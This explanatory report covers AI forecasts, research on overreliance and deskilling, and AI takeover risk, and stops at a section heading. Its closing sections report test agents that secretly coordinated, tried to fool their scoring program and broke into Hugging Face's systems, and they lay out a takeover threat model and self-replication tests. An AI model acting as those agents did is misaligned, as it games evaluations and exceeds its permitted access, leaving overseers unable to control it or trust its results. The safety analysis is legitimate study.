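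In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do research without that help by giving Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and newer models may do better, but the result fits Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's reading of METR's assessment, which is that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. His post is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

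### Why the loop doesn't yet sustain itself

AI could help with research without setting off a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding researchers and computing power. Their answer depends on three numbers:

1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
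2. How much one extra ECI point adds to research effort. Call this *e*.
3. How many ECI points better algorithms add. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1:

1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, so *e* > 0.15

Each new ECI point would therefore have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. To estimate the current value, Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, after a rise of 16 points since February 2025. This gives

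*e* = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

The strength of the loop is then 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6. In a simplified version of the model, a one-point improvement leads to almost 0.6 of a further point, then about 0.3 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. The loop more than doubles the original improvement before dying out. If its strength were above 1, each round would be larger than the one before.

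The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, since it comes from engineers' own reports. Even if their work did speed up fourfold, research output would rise by less, because research also needs computing power. But *e* is probably rising. In October, users of Anthropic's best internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling took fewer than about 4.5 ECI points, the reported gain would pass the threshold. The answers came from informal polls on Slack, and METR regards them as very weak evidence. They are a reason to measure *e* again, not a sign that the loop has taken off.

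Several bottlenecks could also keep the loop weak. A researcher with ten times as many ideas may still have to wait for computing power to test them. The easiest improvements may run out, and new abilities may depend on new data. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid gains in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier work. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this and changed its mind several times during the assessment.

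In September more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly. Exame reported that, according to some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That fits METR's trend. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches three months of work in late 2027 at a 50 per cent success rate and in September 2028 at 80 per cent, assuming the fivefold gap between the two horizons. The doubt about messier work therefore applies to the paper's date too.

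### What forecasters expect

The best-known early forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project presented it as one plausible path, and most of the scenario's writers expected things to take longer. In an update a year later, the project estimated that METR's horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

Other forecasts come from large groups. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines the predictions of its users. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Two forecasts come from Google DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg (CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*) and Demis Hassabis (Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level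 AI could arrive by 2028*).

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (April 2025) | AI that programs better than the best people | March 2027, in the scenario |
| Legg (September 2026) | Minimal AGI | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Hassabis (October 2026) | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system | October 2032 |
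| FRI superforecasters (spring 2026) | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| FRI experts (spring 2026) | Same as FRI superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

Some of these differences come only from wording. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2047 for AI doing every task but 2116 for AI doing every occupation, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Metaculus's later date is for a system that can, among other things, assemble a complicated model car, so it depends partly on robotics. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expects full AGI, which would be capable of achievements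 such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

FRI's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and its experts put the chance of that at 80 per cent. If half of that probability falls before 2050, they give AGI only about a 40 per cent chance by then.

But some forecasters agree on the definition and still disagree about the date. At Davos in January, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to devise something like general relativity, and said it was five to ten years away. Marcus, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepts that definition but expects no AGI this decade. Unless Hassabis has since loosened his definition, he and Marcus now disagree about when AI will meet it. FRI's experts give a date about 20 years later than Hassabis's, even though their threshold is arguably lower because it doesn't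 require Einstein's level of ability.

The main disagreement is probably about what the existing trends measure. Someone who expects skill in mathematics and software to spread to other work, and AI to keep speeding up research, will find 2029 plausible. But a forecaster can accept every benchmark score and still predict 2050 if they expect judgement and long-term learning to require new ideas.

Neither group is an ideal judge. Legg and Hassabis see unreleased systems, but they work for a company that benefits from excitement about AI. Hassabis has also admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. Most outside experts have no such stake, but they can't see results like the ones Anthropic showed METR.

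### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too cautious. In 2021 forecasters recruited by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it scored about 50 per cent. METR's original trend was also too slow. With a doubling time of 207 days, the one-hour horizon of February 2025 would have grown to about six and a half hours by September 2026, but METR's estimate for Astra is about a working week. Changes to the tasks may explain some of this sixfold gap, but probably not all of it.

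Experts also seem to have underestimated the acceleration in research. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August 2025, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. METR estimates roughly a doubling at Anthropic after only 14 months. Although this estimate covers just one company, it makes those odds look low.

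Forecasts about real work have more often been too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and many countries have too few.

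*AI 2027* has done well or badly depending on the measure. Zvi finds that the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. Both can be right, because METR's speed-up refers to progress on well-specified tasks, while Naam's data cover ordinary work inside a company.

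Forecasters also differ in how much they revise their dates. The midpoint of Hassabis's range moved from about 2033 in January 2026 to between 2028 and 2029 in October. If he expects to keep moving his date closer, he should move it now. Legg's forecast has hardly changed. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* traces his even odds of AGI by 2028 to a blog post from 2011, long before modern language models existed. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that forecast and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived.

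Legg's consistency doesn't show that he is right, and a single outcome can't prove a 50 per cent forecast wrong. But he has at least proposed a way to check whether the event has happened. A system would have to pass tests of all the cognitive tasks that people typically do. Teams with full access to the system would then search for weaknesses for months, and would have to find none.

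## How overreliance on AI is measured, and where it already occurs

People can rely too much on AI long before it reaches general intelligence. Researchers measure overreliance by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. They measure the effect on people's own abilities by testing them after taking the AI away.

### Two ways to misuse advice

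Reliance is a behavior, regardless of how people feel about the adviser. A customer may distrust her bank adviser and still follow his advice because she has no better source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures reliance by people's decisions. Each participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Participants overrely on the AI if they switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and underrely on it if they keep a wrong answer when the AI's was right.

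Two ratios show how well people avoid these mistakes:

relative AI reliance = (times she switches to the AI's right answer) / (times she was wrong at first and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (times she keeps her own right answer) / (times she was right at first and the AI was wrong)

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to follow the AI's advice would score 1 on each. The rate of overreliance is 1 minus relative self-reliance.

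Suppose an insurance assessor judges 100 claims as genuine or false. Alone she gets 60 right, and the AI gets 80 right.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Claims | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 76 |

She accepts 24 of the AI's 30 corrections, so her relative AI reliance is 80 per cent. She keeps her right answer in two of the ten cases where the AI wrongly contradicts her, so her relative self-reliance is 20 per cent. Her accuracy still rises from 60 to 76 per cent, and an employer who looked only at accuracy would correctly conclude that the tool works but would not notice the overreliance. If she had accepted all 30 corrections and kept all ten right answers, she would have got 90 claims right.

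Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgment. A simpler measure is the share of all wrong advice that people follow. For the assessor this is 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent, but in ten of those 18 cases she would have been wrong without the AI too.

A high rate of overreliance can be reasonable. When the assessor and the AI disagree, the AI is right 30 times out of 40. If she can't tell which 30, her best policy is always to follow it, which gives her 80 right answers and a self-reliance of zero. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for random errors, which have no pattern a person could spot. Their ratio measures how often people give up right answers. Whether people are to blame for that depends on whether they could have noticed the AI's mistakes or easily checked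 for them.

In their own experiment, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. With plain advice, people switched to the AI's right answer only 30 per cent of the time and kept their own right answer 72 per cent of the time, so underreliance was the bigger problem. But the task was hard, and people working alone were right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Having to answer before seeing the advice may also make people reluctant to change their minds, whereas chatbot users often ask before they have formed an answer.

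### Accepting wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people ask an AI before answering puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In Shaw and Nave's first study, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident justification. People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the chatbot was wrong, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's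 answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 80 per cent figure overstates the damage. People did not always open the chat, so they accepted a wrong answer on about 42 per cent of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. They solved only 14 percentage points fewer of these puzzles than people without a chatbot. So in roughly two thirds of the cases where they accepted a wrong answer, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway, often with the same tempting answer.

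Shaw and Nave did not collect a first answer, so we can only estimate relative self-reliance, using the answers of the group without a chatbot instead. Per 100 puzzles, the chatbot led people to miss about 14 of the 46 they would otherwise have answered correctly, which implies an overreliance rate of about 31 per cent. On puzzles where people opened the chat, the rate was nearer 60 per cent, assuming they would otherwise have done as well as everybody else.

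The results also show the pattern from the insurance example. If the chatbot is right on half the puzzles, people with access solve about 51 per cent, which is better than the 46 per cent they manage alone. At these rates a chatbot raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than

(45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 36 per cent

of the time. People can therefore gain from a poor adviser while accepting most of its mistakes. They also have trouble noticing those mistakes. Access to the chatbot raised their confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, and those who met more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, in which people become less ready to admit ignorance even when the advice is wrong and accuracy pays.

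In one follow-up study, a 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles in general, but there was no reliable sign that it made them less selective about the advice they followed. In another, people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent without the rewards and feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, which suggests they had become better at judging the chatbot's advice, not just more suspicious of it. They still solved only 46 per cent of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64 per cent on a puzzle without it.

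These rates may not hold in everyday life, because today's chatbots rarely fail at puzzles this simple and a participant may reasonably assume that researchers wouldn't supply a broken tool. Some of the people who followed wrong advice may also have checked it and missed the error, rather than surrendering their judgment to the AI. Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*) that the experiments are a clean demonstration, not a complete map of AI use "in the wild". Yet according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, which seven puzzles can't establish.

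### Handing over personal decisions

The ratios can only be calculated for questions with a right answer, and many questions people ask chatbots don't have one. For example, whether someone should leave a partner depends on what they want from life. In such cases, overreliance means letting the AI make a decision that the person would have rejected using their own judgement.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for overreliance in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Privacy-preserving software rated each conversation for the risk that it would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. In one pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of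 hours to wait, and users seemed to send the messages almost unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, although rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. But a rare problem can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at more than 800 million. If each had one conversation a week, and one in 10,000 carried a severe risk, there would be 80,000 such conversations every week.

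These rates measure risk rather than harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. In a few transcripts, users came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The study also rated each conversation separately, so it could easily miss someone who asks for a little guidance on every decision for a year.

Moderate and severe risks also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of user who gives ratings may have changed. It is more troubling that users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to the average one, because a company that trains its models to earn approval could increase overreliance without intending to. Sharma and colleagues say the ratings may instead reflect that people often like to defer.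 Deferring isn't harmful in itself, as when a tired person lets a chatbot choose dinner.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

The harm described so far lasts only as long as the decision. A person who relies on AI may also lose a skill (deskilling) or never acquire it. Most experiments on these effects involve learners.

In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without one. Pupils whose chatbot guided them towards the answer instead of giving it showed no such loss.

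Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) describe the tutor more cautiously, as a partial remedy. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* tested whether a few minutes of help could have a similar harmful effect on adults, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each experiment, roughly half of the participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everybody did three more problems alone.

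| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people who worked alone but only 6 who had the AI, since weak participants with the AI could copy its answers. They noticed the flaw and repeated the experiment with a short test beforehand, to exclude people from both groups by the same standard. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

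Nobody has shown that the six-point gap after ten minutes of AI use grows over months of use, though it would still matter if it did. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so we don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day. Participants also faced no penalty for wrong answers or skipped problems, so someone annoyed at losing a helpful tool might give up on an unpaid fraction problem but persist in an exam.

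The fraction results don't necessarily show that AI damaged anything, either. One group had just practised fractions and the other had mostly watched, so we would expect the first to do better. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading comprehension results, where a loss of effort is more plausible, because few adults become better readers by answering five questions.

Programmers show a similar gap between performing and learning. In a randomised trial at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then quizzed them all on what they had learned. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assisted group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to supervise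 an AI programmer. The trial was small and the quiz followed a single task, but Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

Evidence that experts lose skills they already had is scarcer. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the doctors got an AI system that flagged adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, they had the system on some days but not others, and they found an adenoma in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, as Lenharo reports.

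This was an observational study, so the patients examined without AI after the system was introduced may have been healthier than the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to the system become less motivated and less focused without it. If that is the cause, their ability may be intact, and better habits could restore their performance quickly. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies need to confirm the effect.

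If the drop is real, it changes how a hospital should judge the system. Suppose the AI is available for half of the examinations. For the hospital to find adenomas in as many patients as before, the AI-assisted half would have to reach a rate of

2 × 28.4 − 22.4 = 34.4 per cent

A trial that compared the doctors with and without AI on their first day would miss this cost entirely.

### Why surveys can't settle it

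Much of the public worry about deskilling rests on self-reports. In a survey cited by Lenharo, 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses said they feared losing skills through overreliance on AI. These figures measure fear, which could greatly overstate or understate the actual loss of skills.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful questionnaire. It asked 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities how much they trusted and used generative AI, and how much they reflected, tried to understand and thought critically in their courses. Students who trusted AI and routinely used it reported doing less of all three. Experience with AI didn't protect them, and students who were confident with computers or comfortable with risk were more prone to the pattern.

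Choudhuri and colleagues interpret this as an effect of AI on thinking habits, but the data fit the reverse equally well, since students who dislike effort may turn to AI to avoid it. The study's statistical model assumes that trust affects AI use, which in turn affects habits. It can estimate how strong those effects would be, but a single survey can't establish their direction. A randomised experiment can, because it assigns access to AI at random.

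Self-reports of reliance are also only a rough guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's stated reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

Interviews can suggest how overreliance becomes a habit. Software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described getting stuck on code an AI had written, failing to understand it and asking another AI to fix it. Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of reliance could reinforce itself, because each quick answer shortens people's idea of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel slower and the next request more tempting. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem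 don't find out what they can do. No long-term study has tested either idea.

### Calculators and lost skills

People have always handed skills over to tools, often with good results. Few sailors can still navigate by the stars, but Sharma and colleagues don't count that as a loss of power, because satellite navigation gets sailors where they want to go. Someone could make the same argument about doing fractions by hand, since every phone has a calculator.

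*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds that generative AI shortened the time students spent on mathematics problems and reduced what they learned from them. The paper contrasts this with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which made students much faster without a comparable loss of knowledge. Its explanation is that a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can take over the whole problem, including that decision. This is sensible, though it relies on comparing different tools from different decades, not two groups in one experiment. How much a chatbot takes over also depends on how it is used, because a student can ask it to do only one multiplication.

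Liu and colleagues add that some skills help people learn others. An adult may never need to add fractions by hand, but a child who can't do it will struggle with algebra. Neither side mentions that people can use a calculator without checking its arithmetic, because it is almost never wrong. The programmers in Anthropic's trial do need to check their assistant's code, but they had failed to learn how to find errors.

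Losing a skill does little harm if the tool that replaces it is reliable and always at hand, and nothing else depends on the skill. Navigation by the stars comes close to meeting these conditions for most sailors. Detecting adenomas doesn't meet them if the hospital's AI works only on some days, and first-year algebra doesn't because later mathematics depends on it.

### Designs that help people learn and check

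AI can probably build skill as well as erode it, but there is less evidence that it builds skill. Bastani and colleagues' tutor prevented the loss on the exam, but this doesn't show that it raised scores above those of pupils who had no AI. In the second of Liu and colleagues' experiments, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems without AI. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may be because keener participants preferred hints. Choudhuri and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which software engineering students benefited from AI when they tried the problem first and then used it to clarify a concept or get past an obstacle.

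A fair experiment would randomly assign learners to an AI that gives only hints, an AI that gives answers, or no AI, then test everyone without AI a month later. If the learners given hints scored higher than those with no AI, that would be good evidence that they had learned something from the AI.

For people who want advice and not lessons, the usual proposal is to have the AI explain itself. A reader might then notice that the reasoning makes no sense and reject the answer. In practice, explanations often just make the advice more persuasive:

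- Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's verdict on each hotel review. People accepted more right advice (39 per cent instead of 30) and kept their own right answers about as often as before. This is the most favourable of the results.
- *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that used examples. People followed right advice more often than with explanations that pointed to features of the case. But they kept their own right answers less often than people who got no explanation.
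- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. People still overrode wrong advice only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without explanations, so the explanations didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Splitting the advice up by type of input actually made people less likely to correct its errors.

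Language models are very good at writing fluent explanations of wrong answers. Showing people the evidence may work better than showing them an explanation, because evidence gives them something to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people who used the evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is again only a correlation.

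The rewards and feedback in Shaw and Nave's last study had a clearer benefit, though their effects can't be separated in that study. Immediate feedback is also hard to supply outside a laboratory, because software that could detect a wrong AI answer could usually correct it before the user saw it. An employer could approximate such feedback by occasionally planting errors in the AI's output and telling staff afterwards which ones they missed.

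Asking for the user's own answer first is easy to add to any of these measures. It guarantees at least some independent thought and lets an organisation calculate both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios from ordinary work. However, it takes time, which most people hoped to save by using AI. Liu and colleagues call such measures "band-aids" because people are still tempted to hand everything over. Pupils whose school provides an AI tutor that never gives the answer away can still open an unrestricted chatbot in another tab.

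### Individuals, professions and institutions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals. It shows that people often accept wrong answers they would have rejected on their own, and that learners who get answers from AI tend to do worse when they work without it. How often this happens in ordinary use is largely unknown, because only experimenters know which answers were wrong.

A **profession** depends on AI when its members as a group could no longer do the work to the old standard without it. The colonoscopy study comes closest to measuring this, but it covers only a small part of one specialty. The greater risk may be to people who haven't yet entered the profession. Tapani Rinta-Kahila of the Hanken School of Economics told Lenharo that AI may take over the basic tasks that beginners used to learn from. Experienced programmers could then keep skills that the next generation never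 acquires, and a study of today's experts would not detect the problem.

**Institutional** dependence means that an organisation can no longer work without AI. This can happen even if none of its staff has forgotten anything, for example if it has dismissed half of them. A 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila gives a partial example from before the current wave of AI. Accountants at one firm had used an automated system for more than a decade, and when the firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software company that He and colleagues followed shows an early sign of something similar, since its staff came to review a smaller share of code changes. Their reliance on AI increased, but we can't call it overreliance unless the skipped reviews would have caught mistakes that justified the time spent reviewing.

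Nobody seems to have measured institutional dependence on today's AI directly. The simplest test would be for an organisation to switch off its AI for a week in a few randomly chosen departments, with safeguards for anything urgent, and compare their output and errors with those of the other departments. It would also need to compare them with its own records from before it adopted AI. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether staff had become worse at working without AI or had only lost the help it gives them.

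Take an insurer that once had 40 clerks who each handled five claims a day, or 200 in total. With AI, 20 clerks handle 400. During the drill, the 20 clerks manage three claims each, or 60. Compared with the day before, output has fallen by 85 per cent, which sounds alarming but mostly shows how useful the AI was. Compared with the time before AI, the insurer keeps

60 / 200 = (20 / 40) × (3 / 5) = 30 per cent

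of its old capacity. The first factor is the effect of having fewer clerks, and the second is the effect of each clerk doing less, whether from lost skill or because the firm has scrapped its paper forms. Training could help with the second factor but not with the first. An insurer with perfectly skilled clerks would still be down to half its old capacity.

The drill should also last long enough to show whether output recovers. If the clerks are back to five claims a day by Friday, they were only out of practice. The drill tests only what happens when the AI stops, which everyone notices. To find out whether the clerks catch the AI's mistakes, the insurer would have to plant faulty recommendations among the real ones and count how many reach a customer.

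## How near AI systems are to dominance

AI systems could come to dominate people by taking power from those trying to stop them, or because people hand over one decision after another until they can't take back control. An insurer that can no longer process claims without its AI depends on it, but the AI isn't dominating anyone.

Neither route has an agreed measure. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed assessing loss-of-control risk among the problems researchers need to work on. For now, we can only ask what each route requires and how much of it is already in place.

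### What a takeover would require

For AI systems to take power against resistance, four conditions have to hold:

1. The systems are able to defeat or evade people's attempts to stop them.
2. They are disposed to do so.
3. They have access to enough computers, money or infrastructure to keep going.
4. People fail to reverse what has happened.

The chance of a takeover is the product of four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Someone who puts each at 30 per cent gets 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. Someone who puts each at 70 per cent gets 24 per cent, about thirty times as high. Moderate disagreements about each condition therefore produce a huge disagreement about the risk. It is also easy to make the mistake of basing the later probabilities on what today's systems can do, when a system that could defeat human defences would probably also be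 good at acquiring computers and at hiding.

### Replication, persuasion and hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for self-replication because a company can switch off a model running only on its own computers, but not copies that have spread to other people's. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power without help. Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

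AISI's benchmark for this, RepliBench, tests the steps separately, in a sealed environment with simulated cloud providers and payment services where possible. UK AISI says that a model that can't do all the steps probably can't replicate, but that passing every step doesn't guarantee that a model can put them together. Suppose replication takes four steps, and a model manages each one 60 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all four in

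0.6⁴ ≈ 13 per cent

of its attempts. With twenty independent attempts, it would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though. An identity check that stops the model once will probably stop it every time, and each failure gives somebody a chance to notice.

AISI's judgement is also a year old, and the best models' time horizon on software tasks has since grown from a few hours to about a working week. AISI would have to repeat its tests before we could apply the results to the models of late 2026.

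Systems that can't overpower people might still persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

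AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The advantage is still useful, because nobody slows the AI down outside an experiment. However, changing a stranger's mind about a political issue is much easier than getting a security engineer to hand over a password, because the engineer has training, colleagues to ask and a strong reason to refuse.

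Developers rate hacking more highly than any other ability of their models. OpenAI warned in August that models of Astra's class might have "cyber-critical capabilities", and on 1 September it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A company that rates its own product has a conflict of interest, since a frightening rating can also serve as advertising. But this rating also had a drawback for OpenAI, which limited access to Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The rating doesn't measure how likely the model is to use those abilities against people's wishes.

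More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to Inside Privacy. According to heise's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report found that AI systems have become better at operating on their own, that autonomous systems make it harder for people to step in and limit damage, and that a risk of losing control remains.

### The breach of Hugging Face

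The best evidence about disposition comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report.

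OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Some 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

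Many of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of them, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test, and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they got their answers. They set out to fool the program, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the program worked.

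OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not make this check. Wijk and colleagues point out that the agents could have got full marks by simply submitting the answers they had.

Early accounts described the motive differently. In July, Fortune reported that the agents were looking for answers, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The investigators revised the claim that the agents were looking for answers more than they revised Carreira's claim. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, the main motive was understanding the scoring program for about 60 and finding solutions for about 30. An AI classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. "Motive" here means what an agent wrote in its reasoning before it acted, which may not fully record what caused the action.

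### Exceeding instructions without seeking lasting power

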